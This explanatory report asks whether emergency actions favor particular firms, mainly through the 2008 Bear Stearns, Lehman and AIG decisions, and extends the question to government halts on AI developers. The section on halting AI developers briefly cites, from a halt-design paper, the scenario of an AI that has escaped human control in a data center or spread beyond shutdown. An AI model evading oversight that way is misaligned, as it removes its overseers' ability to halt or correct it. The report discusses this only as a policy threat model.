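# Favoritism in emergency rescues of firms, and the risk of selective halts on AI developers

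## What is selective treatment in an emergency, and when is it favoritism?

Governments mostly deal with companies through general rules that apply to every firm of a given kind and change slowly. In an emergency, they may treat firms individually. A central bank may lend to one collapsing firm over a weekend and refuse another, and a ministry may order one company to withdraw a product while its competitors keep selling theirs. Officials have these powers because some harms spread faster than legislatures and courts can act, but people have long worried that officials will use such discretion to favor friends or punish enemies.

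The classic case is the 2008 financial crisis. Within six months, US authorities rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, let another, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt, and rescued the insurer AIG a day later. A case involving AI followed in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models and the company took both offline, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions later that month, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

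Few people want to abolish such powers, though doing so would end the worry. Anthropic, while objecting to the order, told AP that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. For finance, the fullest argument for such powers comes from the legal scholars Gordon and Muller (2010), in *Avoiding Eight-Alarm Fires in the Political Economy of Systemic Risk Management*. They point out that early action limits the damage, and that officials who must ask for new powers in mid-crisis have to frighten the public to get them. When the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue fund on 29 September 2008, the stock market lost more than $1 trillion. Gordon and Muller proposed writing the power into law beforehand and letting officials use it only if the Treasury, the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or "the Fed") and the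 Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, all agreed. That would restrain a single official with a grudge, but it would be less effective against a preference that all three agencies shared.

### Emergency lending in 2008

The Fed rescued Bear Stearns and AIG under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, when thousands of banks had failed and sound businesses could not borrow. Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* counts only 123 loans under the section over four years, worth $1.5 million in total, and then none for some seventy years.

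In 2008, the law allowed the Fed to lend to any individual, partnership or corporation on four main conditions (Federal Reserve, 2015). Circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent". At least five members of the Fed's Board of Governors had to vote for the loan. The regional Reserve Bank making the loan needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks. The borrower also had to secure the loan to the Reserve Bank's satisfaction, normally by pledging assets as collateral, which the lender keeps if the borrower fails to pay.

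These conditions left much to the Fed's judgment. The phrase "unusual and exigent" has no specific legal definition, and by 2008 the Fed had issued no rule on how it would use the power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a briefing for members of Congress. The lender itself decided whether the collateral was good enough. The conditions allowed the Fed to lend but never required it to, so a firm that passed the same tests as an earlier borrower had no claim to the same help. The briefing quotes a 2002 review in which some observers saw the section as a "ticking time bomb of political chicanery".

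Congress had widened the Fed's discretion in 1991 by dropping a requirement that the collateral be of the kinds banks could pledge for ordinary Fed loans. Goldman Sachs and other large securities firms had lobbied for easier access, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Governmental Rescues of “Too-Big-to-Fail” Financial Institutions* (2010). Lobbying for access that any securities firm might use falls short of obtaining a private favor, though the firms that lobbied were also the ones likely to need it.

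In 2008 the Fed used Section 13(3) to open six lending programs to whole classes of borrowers and to give tailored help to four firms: Bear Stearns, AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America. Complaints about selection mostly concern the tailored help. Total credit under the section peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, and the Congressional Research Service reports that borrowers repaid all of it with interest, leaving the Fed more than $30 billion in profit. This is good evidence that taxpayers didn't lose money on the loans, but it doesn't show that the Fed was fair to the firms it turned away.

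Formally, the Board in Washington authorized a loan, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made it, and the Treasury had no vote. In practice, the Treasury was also involved. Geithner (2008), then the New York Fed's president, described the Bear Stearns decision to the Senate in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*. On the evening of Thursday 13 March, the securities regulator told the Fed and the Treasury that Bear would file for bankruptcy the next morning. The New York Fed sent examiners to look at the firm's books overnight. At 5 a.m. officials from the New York Fed, the Board and the Treasury held a conference call, and the Board then agreed to a loan with the Treasury secretary's support. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced that the AIG loan also had the Treasury's "full support".

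The Treasury's role matters because the president can remove its secretary at any time, while Fed governors serve long fixed terms. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball (2016) concludes from the investigators' records that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson was the main decision-maker in the Lehman case, although only the Fed had the legal authority.

The haste came from the way these firms borrowed. An investment bank holds assets that pay off over years, such as mortgage securities, and funds many of them with loans that may fall due the next day. Much of this borrowing is in the repo market, where a firm sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back soon after at a set price. A repo lender who hears a bad rumor doesn't need to check whether it is true, because it is safer not to renew the loan. The borrower must then raise cash by selling assets quickly at low prices, and the losses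 reduce its capital. Bear Stearns and Lehman each had debts of more than 30 times their owners' capital, so a fall of about 3 percent in the value of their assets would eliminate that capital.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report describes Bear Stearns's wary lenders demanding more collateral and higher interest through the autumn of 2007. In March 2008, the firm used up virtually all its liquid assets in four days. AIG also ran short of cash, but for different reasons. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller insures the buyer against losses on a debt security, and the banks that bought them could demand more collateral when AIG's credit rating fell. By September 2008, AIG had posted more than $30 billion in collateral, and early that month the borrowers in its separate securities-lending business wanted $24 billion in cash back.

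Officials acting quickly in an emergency often cannot tell whether a firm has lost its capital or is only short of cash. This makes later accusations of favoritism hard to settle, because an honest guess and a biased one can lead to the same decision.

The table lists the main outcomes of 2008. Most of it comes from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff, but the Merrill Lynch price comes from a Minneapolis Fed timeline and the first Wachovia date comes from the FDIC.

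| Date in 2008 | Firm | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 March | Bear Stearns, investment bank | The Fed lent to it through JPMorgan Chase, then agreed to help finance JPMorgan's takeover, eventually with a $29 billion loan. |
| 6–7 September | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage finance companies | Their regulator took control of both. The Treasury agreed to buy up to $100 billion of preferred stock in each. |
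| 15 September | Lehman Brothers, investment bank | Officials looked for a buyer over the weekend but committed no public money. The firm filed for bankruptcy. |
| 15 September | Merrill Lynch, investment bank | It agreed to sell itself to Bank of America for $50 billion. The Treasury later put $20 billion more into Bank of America, which had asked for help with the purchase. |
| 16 September | AIG, insurer | The Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion. The Treasury received rights to 79.9 percent of the company. |
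| 25 September | Washington Mutual, savings bank | The FDIC closed it and sold most of it to JPMorgan. Depositors kept their money; unsecured bondholders got no protection. |
| 29 September–3 October | Wachovia, bank | The FDIC agreed to share losses in a sale to Citigroup. Wells Fargo then made a better offer without assistance. |
| October–November | Citigroup, bank | The Treasury bought $45 billion of preferred stock and joined the Fed and the FDIC in covering part of the losses on about $310 billion of assets. |

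Some of this unevenness comes from the law. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had their own regulator, which Congress had given the power to take them over only that July. The FDIC handled failing banks that took insured deposits, and it could protect more creditors than usual if it and the Fed recommended an exception and the Treasury approved. Wachovia was the first bank to get such an exception. The different treatment of AIG and Washington Mutual is therefore weak evidence of favoritism, since different agencies were applying different tests. Lehman's treatment is harder to explain this way. The Congressional Research Service calls Lehman similar to Bear Stearns, and the same lending power covered both. Fed officials have said that Lehman lacked adequate collateral, but Ball disputes this.

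### Selective treatment, favoritism and comparators

Selective treatment occurs when an authority acts on one firm but not on another in a similar position, whether its reasons are good or bad. Favoritism is the narrower and more serious charge that ties, politics or rivalry explain the choice, rather than a relevant difference between the firms. Testing that charge requires a comparator, a firm similar enough to the one acted on that treating the two differently needs a reason.

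Suppose two lenders of the same size, Ash and Birch, each need $10 billion by Monday morning. Ash can pledge government bonds worth $12 billion. Birch has only a half-built office tower, which nobody can value over a weekend. The central bank lends to Ash and lets Birch fail. This is selective treatment, and Birch's owners may fairly ask for an explanation. The central bank can give a good one, which is that the law requires adequate collateral and only Ash had it.

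Suppose instead that Birch has the same $12 billion in bonds, and customers and debts just like Ash's. The central bank again lends only to Ash, whose chairman is an old colleague of the central bank's governor. The firms no longer differ in any relevant way, so the friendship is the obvious explanation to suspect. But the comparison alone does not prove favoritism, because the officials may have misread Birch's accounts or run out of time. Favoritism is a claim about why the officials chose as they did, so proving it also takes evidence about their reasons.

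Real cases are harder to judge, partly because people disagree about which differences are relevant. The 2008 statute had conditions about collateral and other sources of credit, but none about how much harm a firm's collapse would do to everyone else. The Federal Reserve (2008) nevertheless justified the AIG loan on that ground. It is reasonable for a central bank to consider potential harm to the financial system. But that criterion can be interpreted broadly, and an official who may decide after the fact which differences counted will almost always find one that supports the decision.

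Timing complicates the comparison too. AIG came close to failing a day after Lehman's bankruptcy, which had already shaken markets, so the two firms' situations differed partly because of what the authorities had just done. The rescued firm is also not always the main beneficiary. AIG later paid about $80 billion to more than twenty American and European financial institutions, and a critic looking for favoritism might examine them first.

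### What it means to halt an AI developer

An emergency halt is an order to suspend the training, release or operation of an AI model at short notice. The most likely targets are frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) mainly covers a halt that would bind every developer in the world, but its distinctions between stages of AI work also help in analyzing a halt on one company.

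A halt on training stops the long computing runs that produce a model. It can extend to post-training, the work that shapes a trained model's behavior or adds skills. An authority could enforce it by capping the computing power a developer may use, or by having the chips shut off. Customers notice nothing at first, because the existing products keep running. The developer loses time, which puts it at a disadvantage when its competitors are still training.

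A halt on release applies to a model that already exists. The developer may not offer the model to the public but can keep using it in-house, for instance to write software or help with research, unless the order forbids that too. Such an order deals with misuse by outsiders but does much less about a model that is dangerous inside the company's own systems.

A halt on continued operation shuts down a model that people are already using. Barnett and colleagues note that once a dangerous system exists, controls have to focus on inference, the running of a trained model, because restrictions on training come too late. Their examples of an emergency are a data center running an AI that has escaped human control and an AI that someone is using for a large cyberattack. This kind of halt is the most disruptive commercially, because customers lose a service they may have built their work around.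 The June 2026 order had this effect, since Anthropic had put one of the two models on general release that same week.

Models also differ in how easily they can be halted. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically fairly simple to shut down a model that runs only in data centers, while a system that has spread to personal computers may be impossible to stop. The same problem arises when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may then hold a copy. If two models were equally dangerous, but one ran only on its maker's servers and the other was free to download, an order could stop the first but would barely affect the second. This would look like favoritism to the halted company, but the authority could point to a relevant difference between the two models.

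In a rescue, an authority can favor a firm by lending to it. A halt imposes a burden instead of conferring a benefit, so the authority favors a firm by sparing it. This is harder to detect, because a loan leaves a contract and an entry in the central bank's accounts, whereas a decision to leave a company alone may leave no record. An authority can also misuse a halt to hurt a company it dislikes, without meaning to help any other. The halted company's competitors will probably gain customers whatever the motive, so their gain is weak evidence that anyone meant to help them.

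## Why was Bear Stearns rescued and Lehman Brothers left to fail?

Bear Stearns is the closest comparison to Lehman Brothers. Both investment banks had large holdings of mortgage assets, and both ran out of cash in about a week. On 9 September 2008, six days before Lehman's bankruptcy, Geithner asked his staff at the New York Fed for a quick list of the differences and similarities between the two firms, according to *September 2008*, the Lehman chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Lehman was nearly twice as big, which was, if anything, a reason to fear its failure more. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, heard that week that its positions would be much harder to unwind than Bear's.

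### How the Fed rescued Bear Stearns

Bear's cash and easily sold securities fell from $18 billion on Monday 10 March to $2 billion on Thursday. On Friday the New York Fed lent $12.9 billion to JPMorgan Chase, which lent it to Bear with $13.8 billion of securities as collateral. Ball explains that the loan went through JPMorgan because a commercial bank could borrow from the Fed's regular lending window and Bear could not.

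This bridge loan gave Bear less time than it expected. The Fed had authorized the loan for up to 28 days, but by Friday evening officials were telling Bear's chief executive to find a buyer before markets opened on Monday, according to Yale New Bagehot's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. The news that Bear needed the Fed's money had frightened its lenders further. All three big rating agencies downgraded the firm that day, and its shares fell 47 percent.

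Over the weekend Geithner and Treasury Secretary Paulson brokered a sale of Bear to JPMorgan at $2 a share, later raised to $10. The stock had traded at $159 less than a year before. JPMorgan also guaranteed Bear's obligations immediately, which stopped the run because Bear's lenders now had a claim on a much stronger bank. Bear repaid the bridge loan on Monday with $4 million in interest.

JPMorgan did not want about $30 billion of Bear's mortgage-related assets, so the New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane LLC, to buy them. On 24 March the New York Fed said it would lend the company $29 billion and JPMorgan would lend $1 billion. In June, after a review of the portfolio, the New York Fed (2008) announced final amounts of $28.82 billion and $1.15 billion. JPMorgan's loan ranked below the Fed's, so JPMorgan would bear the first $1.15 billion of any loss and the Fed the rest. A fall of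 just under 4 percent in the portfolio's value would have used up JPMorgan's share. The starting value was Bear's own valuation as of 14 March.

Any loss to the Fed would have fallen partly on taxpayers. Paulson acknowledged in a letter to Geithner on 17 March, quoted in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, that a loss would reduce the earnings the New York Fed hands over to the Treasury. Maiden Lane repaid the Fed with interest in June 2012, and by 2018 the public had a net gain of about $2.5 billion, according to the New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions*. Ball points out that the Fed might have lost substantial sums if markets had not recovered as strongly as they did in 2009, so the profit is weak evidence that the loan was safe when the Fed made it.

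Bernanke later told the Commission that he had feared most for the $2.5 trillion repo market, from which all the investment banks borrowed. If Bear defaulted, its lenders would seize the collateral and sell it quickly, prices would fall, and lenders might stop financing the other banks too. The same reasoning applied to Lehman six months later.

On the Sunday of the Bear sale, the Fed also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), which made overnight loans to the big investment banks. A bank whose repo lenders stopped lending could now pledge much of the same collateral to the Fed. Lehman therefore entered its crisis with a source of emergency cash that had come too late to help Bear.

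### Lehman's last weekend

Lehman spent the summer looking for an investor. On Tuesday 9 September, news broke that its best prospect, the Korea Development Bank, had ended talks, and the next day Lehman reported another large loss. By Ball's measure, its usable cash and liquid securities fell from $22 billion on Tuesday to $1.4 billion on Friday.

That Friday evening Paulson gathered the heads of the large Wall Street firms at the New York Fed and told them that any rescue would have to be private. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, remembered the message as "not a penny". The refusal may have started partly as a bluff. An internal Fed plan from that week recommended that officials decide the most they were willing to finance and not tell the bankers. H. Rodgin Cohen, a lawyer for Lehman, thought the government was playing chicken. By Sunday the refusal no longer looked like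 a bluff. Paulson's chief of staff, Jim Wilkinson, wrote to a JPMorgan executive that the US government was "united behind no money".

Two potential buyers had been reviewing Lehman's finances. Bank of America dropped out and bought Merrill Lynch instead. The British bank Barclays reached a tentative deal on Saturday. It would pay $3 billion for all of Lehman except $40 billion of hard-to-sell assets, which a group of Wall Street firms would finance. The structure resembled the Bear Stearns sale, except that private firms would provide the financing instead of the Fed.

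Barclays' deal to buy Lehman collapsed on Sunday morning because Barclays could not immediately guarantee Lehman's obligations. The New York Fed required this guarantee, which JPMorgan had given for Bear. British law required Barclays' shareholders to vote on it, and the vote would take 30 to 60 days to organize. Britain's Financial Services Authority declined to waive the vote, and its chairman wanted the New York Fed to give the guarantee instead. Paulson refused. The Commission notes that a guarantee from the Fed could have exposed it to tens of billions of dollars in losses, and that Barclays' shareholders might still have voted the purchase down.

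The participants disagree about who ended Barclays' deal to buy Lehman. Hector Sants of the British regulator recalled in the Taipei Times (2009) that he and Barclays' chief executive concluded on Saturday that no deal was possible without a US financial guarantee. Some of those at the New York Fed told CNNMoney (2008) that the regulator drew back partly because the Fed had ruled out assistance. Others had heard that the regulator doubted that Barclays was strong enough. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, said two years later that he had vetoed the purchase to protect British taxpayers. Baxter said Barclays had known about the guarantee all along, and suspected that the British government's discomfort was the real obstacle.

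These accounts matter because officials later cited the lack of a buyer as a reason they could not lend. If Sants is right, Lehman lacked a buyer partly because the US government had refused to support one. The Americans look less responsible in Darling's version, since he might have blocked even a subsidized purchase.

On Sunday afternoon Baxter told Lehman's executives that the parent company should file for bankruptcy by midnight. The Fed would keep lending only to the firm's New York broker-dealer, which traded securities, so that it could wind down in an orderly way. Lehman's directors asked Christopher Cox, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whether he was ordering them to file. After consulting Baxter, he replied that the decision was theirs. The firm filed at 1:45 on Monday morning.

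AIG had warned the New York Fed on Friday that its cash would run out in five to ten days. On Monday Geithner tried to arrange a private loan of $75 billion, but the banks backed out that evening, partly because of the panic after Lehman's failure. On Tuesday the Fed approved its $85 billion loan to AIG. In return, AIG gave the government most of its ownership, pledged all its assets, including its shares in its insurance subsidiaries, and agreed to pay 8.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. The terms were harsh for AIG's shareholders, but the loan kept the company out of bankruptcy.

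### The officials' explanation

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson maintain that they wanted to save Lehman but had no lawful way to do it. They say Lehman's collateral fell far short of what the law required for a loan of the size it needed. Without a buyer to guarantee its debts, the run would have continued. Bernanke told the Commission in 2010 that a loan would only have paid off fleeing lenders, and that the firm would still have failed and left taxpayers with tens of billions of dollars in losses. He also said the government had no power to put capital into such a firm until October 2008.

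One email from the weekend gives this some support. On Sunday afternoon Bernanke wrote to a colleague that, as he understood it, the private money on offer and loans from the Fed would not together have been enough to keep Lehman going. But he was worried about a shortage of capital, while the later argument was that Lehman had too little collateral to borrow against.

Bernanke first explained the decision to Congress on 23 September 2008. He testified that Lehman's troubles were well known and that investors had had time to protect themselves, and he did not mention collateral or the law. The collateral argument first appeared in his speech of 7 October. He told the Commission in 2010 that he regretted "not being more straightforward" in the September testimony. He may have had a decent reason to be vague, since saying during a panic that he lacked the power to rescue firms could have made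 the panic worse. But his explanation changed within two weeks, so it deserves less trust than one that officials wrote down at the time.

### Ball's case against it

Ball tests the collateral claim with two calculations. One imagines the worst possible run. Lehman had about $570 billion in liabilities, of which $115 billion was unsecured debt that would not fall due for at least a year. Suppose that everyone else demanded cash at once and that Lehman could sell nothing. It would need to borrow

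$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion.

As Lehman paid off its secured lenders, it would get back the assets it had pledged to them and could offer those to the Fed as collateral. On realistic valuations, its assets were worth about $570 billion, so its collateral would exceed the loan by $115 billion.

Ball's other calculation estimates that Lehman would probably have needed to borrow about $88 billion for weeks or months, given the specific drains on its cash that week. He counts at least $131 billion in assets that the PDCF would have accepted as collateral, or nearly $1.50 for each dollar borrowed. He admits that the $88 billion is speculative. Lehman's New York broker-dealer borrowed $28 billion from the PDCF on the first day after the bankruptcy and $20 billion on each of the next two. This is only a partial check, but he finds it consistent with his estimate for the whole firm.

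Ball's evidence about the officials' reasoning is harder to dispute than his estimates. Staff at the New York Fed and the Board had been studying ways to help Lehman since March. In the surviving record of their discussions, Ball found little about whether Lehman had enough collateral and nothing about legal limits under Section 13(3). Officials raised both points only after the bankruptcy (Ball 2018, *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*). The Commission asked Bernanke how large the shortfall was in dollars and got no answer, and the Fed never gave it a written analysis showing that the collateral was inadequate. Baxter testified that the Fed had never seriously considered a loan to the parent company. If so, it is hard to see how officials could have found that such a loan would be unlawful.

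The Fed's lending terms are the most direct evidence on whether it treated Lehman selectively. On 14 September, the day the Barclays deal fell through, the Fed widened its Primary Dealer Credit Facility to accept shares, whole loans and low-rated bonds as collateral, so that the other investment banks could replace any funding they lost when Lehman failed. Lehman's New York broker-dealer could use the wider facility too, but on worse terms. The Fed discounted the newly accepted collateral by 7 to 12 percent for most borrowers, so $100 of securities would support a loan of $88 to $93. For Lehman's broker-dealer, it discounted many securities by 20 percent.

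The unit could also pledge only assets that had been on its own books on Friday 12 September, so it could not gather collateral from elsewhere in Lehman and pass the borrowed cash to the London broker-dealer. The Fed refused to lend to the London broker-dealer directly. If the London broker-dealer defaulted, it would bring down the parent, which had guaranteed many of its debts. On 21 September, a week after that refusal, the Fed opened the PDCF to the London units of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

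Timing explains part of the difference. By 21 September officials had seen the damage from Lehman's bankruptcy and had good reason to be more generous. The larger discounts are also defensible, because lending to a broker-dealer is riskier when its parent is about to go bankrupt. But the Fed set the stricter and looser terms on the same weekend, and Ball says policymakers have given no clear rationale for the Friday cutoff. The restrictions make most sense if officials had already decided that the parent company would fail, so they cannot explain that decision.

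Ball also argues that the Fed took more risk on the firms it saved than it would have on Lehman. The Fed could have lent to Lehman overnight and reviewed the loan each morning. It lent to Maiden Lane for ten years against assets that were hard to sell. AIG's collateral included untraded shares in insurance companies, and Ball thinks the collateral might have been worth less than the $85 billion loan.

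Ball's view that Paulson made the decision rests partly on how officials behaved that weekend. Paulson flew to New York and ran the negotiations, Geithner deferred to him, and Bernanke stayed in Washington and received reports. CNNMoney reported that when Lehman's president pleaded against bankruptcy on Sunday, Paulson told him he was arguing for his own firm's interest ("talking your own book"). Whether Paulson made the decision matters for accountability because Congress had set no test for a Treasury secretary to apply.

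### The replies to Ball

The main objection is that Lehman was insolvent, meaning it owed more than it owned. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz make this case in the Money and Banking article. They cite a 2013 estimate by William Cline and Joseph Gagnon that Lehman's net worth was between minus $100 billion and minus $200 billion. They add that Lehman had shown its books to potential investors around the world, and nobody except Barclays had wanted to buy it.

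The estimate matters for Ball's worst case, in which Lehman might have had to borrow $455 billion. With liabilities of $570 billion and a net worth of minus $100 billion, Lehman would have had $470 billion in assets, only $15 billion more than the loan. With a net worth of minus $200 billion, its assets would have fallen $85 billion short of the loan. Ball's more likely scenario is less affected because it relies on a smaller group of assets that the Fed had already agreed to accept.

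Bankers who examined Lehman's books at the time found a much smaller shortfall. Lehman reported a net worth of $28 billion. Ball says that about $60 billion of its assets were questionable, and that other financial institutions thought Lehman had overvalued them by $15 billion to $30 billion. That would put Lehman's net worth between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, who had seen the figures, told the Commission that he still could not say whether Lehman had been solvent.

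The 2008 statute did not require a borrower to be solvent, and Cecchetti and Schoenholtz say they lack the expertise to judge the strictly legal question. They object to lending to insolvent firms mainly on policy grounds. A secured loan to an insolvent firm lets short-term creditors escape and puts the central bank ahead of the bondholders who remain. That amounts to choosing winners and losers, which they think elected officials should do. The loan also doesn't replace the firm's missing capital. Once people learn that a central bank lends to insolvent firms, they will suspect that any firm borrowing from it is insolvent.

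They say Lehman was left to fail because in 2008 no US authority could quickly take over and restructure an investment bank of its size and complexity, and Congress had not approved money to recapitalize one. They think Bear Stearns was different because in March observers still seemed to believe it was solvent. Gordon and Muller also describe officials that autumn as struggling within the limits of the law, but believe that intervening at Lehman would have avoided some of the economic distress that followed. Congress later created new powers to wind down such firms and barred the Fed from designing emergency loans for a single company.

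The missing tools would explain why officials could not have guaranteed Lehman's survival, but the tools explain less well why officials refused it short-term loans. Ball proposed keeping Lehman open on PDCF loans for the month or two that Barclays' shareholders needed to vote, or at worst for long enough to sell its businesses gradually. Even a firm that is certain to fail can do less damage if it closes over six months instead of overnight. Whether the Fed would have been repaid in full depends on the disputed value of Lehman's assets.

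The legal scholar Eric Posner has argued that the Fed stretched the law to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG. The terms of both rescues make this view plausible. Section 13(3) allows the Fed to make loans, but the New York Fed created Maiden Lane itself and supplied nearly all the money to buy Bear's assets, an arrangement that worked much like a purchase. In AIG's case, the government received a majority stake in the company as well as a promise of repayment.

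Posner's argument could be used against either the refusal to lend to Lehman or the two rescues. Officials who read the statute generously in March and again on 16 September cannot easily claim that it prevented them from lending on 14 September. But the inconsistency does not show which decisions were wrong. The refusal may have been lawful, and the rescues may have exceeded what the statute allowed.

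### Law, politics or favoritism

The different treatment has three main explanations. The law may have prevented a rescue of Lehman. Officials may have feared that another bailout would provoke a political backlash and create moral hazard, since firms take bigger risks when they expect a rescue. Or officials may have favored particular firms. The best evidence for choosing among these explanations is what people wrote before anyone knew how the bankruptcy would turn out.

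The emails from that week mostly concern politics and moral hazard. On 9 September Wilkinson wrote to a Treasury colleague that he couldn't "stomach us bailing out lehman" and expected the press to be horrible. Patricia Mosser, a senior official at the New York Fed, wrote that another Fed investment like the one in Bear Stearns would set a "horrible precedent", and that bankruptcy would be a mess but would fix the moral hazard problem. On the Friday, after a colleague expressed hope that the Fed would not have to protect some of Lehman's debt holders, Fed governor Kevin Warsh replied that he hoped it would protect nothing. On Ball's account, Paulson made the final decision, and he had ruled out assistance because "I can't be Mr. Bailout".

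John Thain, who ran Merrill Lynch and spent the weekend at the New York Fed, told the Commission that he recalled no discussion of whether the government could legally save Lehman, only that officials were unwilling to. He was an outsider and might have missed such a discussion, but his account fits what Ball found in the Fed's records.

Officials probably lent to AIG on Tuesday because they had underestimated the damage from Lehman's failure and changed course when they saw it. That would reconcile the loan with the political explanation, even though a second bailout was no more popular on Tuesday than on Sunday. Bernanke has said he never doubted that Lehman's failure would be a catastrophe, but Ball finds this inconsistent with what Bernanke and others said shortly before the bankruptcy. Even on 16 September, some members of the Fed's policy committee argued that letting Lehman fail had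 been right, because a rescue would have strengthened the belief that some firms were too big to fail.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reached a similar view. It attributed the decision not to rescue Lehman to the lack of a buyer, uncertainty about the firm's losses, concern about moral hazard and political reaction, and a mistaken belief that markets were prepared. It concluded that officials offered the legal justification after the fact. Its chairman, Phil Angelides, had said at a 2010 hearing that he saw "a conscious policy decision not to rescue the entity", as HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair* reported.

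The Commission also found that the government's inconsistency in rescuing Bear Stearns, taking over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, refusing to save Lehman and then saving AIG had "increased uncertainty and panic in the market". On this view, selective treatment can do harm even when every decision is honest, because lenders cannot tell which firms the government will support and may withdraw their money from all of them. It is uncertain how much harm this did in 2008. Dimon thought a similar crisis would have come even if the government had saved Lehman. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz agree, citing an estimate that the US financial system already had a capital shortfall of more than $900 billion at the end of July.

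Lehman's former chief executive, Richard Fuld, came closer to alleging favoritism. He told the Commission that the government had denied Lehman "the support given to each of its competitors", according to The Fiscal Times' *Panel Investigates Lehman Brothers Collapse* (2010). This is a largely fair description of the outcome. The New York Fed and the FDIC also rejected Lehman's request to become a bank holding company, a status that brings a firm under the Fed's supervision. Geithner called the request "gimmicky", but Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley got the same status in the week after Lehman's bankruptcy. This shows selective treatment but doesn't establish favoritism.

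No evidence supports the popular charge that Paulson, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs, let Lehman fail because it was his old firm's rival. The Commission did not include this rivalry among the reasons it listed for the decision, and Ball, who is as critical of the officials as anyone, attributes the decision to politics and a misjudgment of the damage it would cause. Morgan Stanley also received the better lending terms that Goldman got, and Merrill's London unit gained access to the PDCF too, so the terms look like a policy for the surviving investment banks rather than favoritism toward Goldman.

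Paulson's conduct that week also fits the theory poorly. He urged Bank of America to take another look at Lehman, told its chief executive to put on his "imagination hat" when he resisted, and appealed personally to Darling to save the Barclays deal. If either sale had gone through, Goldman would have faced a competitor with a much stronger owner. The bankruptcy instead put Goldman's own funding under pressure within days. It is a separate question whether Goldman gained from the AIG rescue, which led to large payments to AIG's counterparties.

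Personal connections did not save Lehman either. One of its executives, George Walker, was a second cousin of President George W. Bush. Ball repeats a journalist's account that Walker phoned the White House on the last afternoon and asked to speak to the president, and that nobody called him back.

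## Why were AIG's counterparties paid in full?

When the Fed rescued AIG in September 2008, it also helped the company's counterparties, the banks that had bought credit default swaps from it. In November these banks received par, or full face value, for securities whose market value had fallen by more than half. Société Générale of France received the most, followed by Goldman Sachs, Paulson's old firm. O'Hara (2009) reports in *TARP Watchdog* that critics called the payments "backdoor bailouts".

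### How the swaps drained AIG's cash

AIG's subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold the swaps on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pay investors from a pool of other debts, here largely mortgages. About 140 contracts caused most of the trouble. They covered CDOs with a face value of $71.5 billion and protected about 20 financial institutions, according to *Financial Crisis* (2011), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

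An ordinary insurer pays when a loss occurs. AIG had to hand over cash much earlier, when the market price of a CDO fell or a rating agency downgraded AIG. Suppose a bank owned a CDO with a face value of $100 million, and its price fell to $60 million. AIG might have to post $40 million in cash as collateral, even if the CDO was still making every payment. If the price then recovered to $70 million, the bank would return $10 million.

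Posting collateral used up AIG's cash, which made a downgrade more likely, and a downgrade let the banks demand more collateral. After the rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September, it had to find about $32 billion in fifteen days, according to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to oversee the bailouts.

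Hardly anyone was trading these CDOs, so their prices were partly guesswork. The lower the valuations were, the more collateral AIG had to give the banks. GAO found that the two sides' valuations of a $71 billion portfolio differed by $4.3 billion.

The Fed's $85 billion loan gave AIG cash but did not stop the collateral calls. By 22 October AIG had drawn $72.3 billion of the loan. The company was due to report a large quarterly loss on 10 November, and the New York Fed expected another downgrade and more collateral calls unless a solution was ready by then.

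### How Maiden Lane III ended the contracts

Throughout October, AIG tried to persuade the banks to cancel the swaps in return for cash, but on 31 October the New York Fed told it to stop. The New York Fed and its advisers, including a division of the asset manager BlackRock, were considering three plans of their own.

In one design, the banks would have sold their CDOs to a new company and lent it part of the purchase price, and their loans would have absorbed losses before the Fed's loan. One adviser thought negotiating this could take a year or longer. In another, a company with the Fed's backing would have taken over AIG's side of the swaps, and the banks would have kept their CDOs and given up collateral. New York Fed officials doubted they had the legal authority for this. Neither design would have given the banks par immediately.

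The New York Fed chose the remaining design because it was the simplest and quickest. It set up a company called Maiden Lane III and lent it $24.3 billion. AIG put in $5 billion, which it borrowed under its existing Fed loan and which would bear the first losses. In November and December, Maiden Lane III bought CDOs from 16 banks at their current market value. The banks canceled the swaps and kept the collateral that AIG had already posted, which they would otherwise have had to return if prices recovered. The purchase price and the collateral together came to roughly par:

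$27.1 billion in new payments + $35.0 billion in collateral = $62.1 billion.

For Goldman Sachs the sum was

$5.6 billion + $8.4 billion = $14.0 billion,

and for Société Générale it was

$6.9 billion + $9.6 billion = $16.5 billion.

The table gives the Congressional Oversight Panel's breakdown in billions of dollars. Its total is $0.1 billion higher than the usual figure.

| Bank | New payment | Collateral kept | Total |
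|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | 6.9 | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | 5.6 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| Deutsche Bank | 2.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
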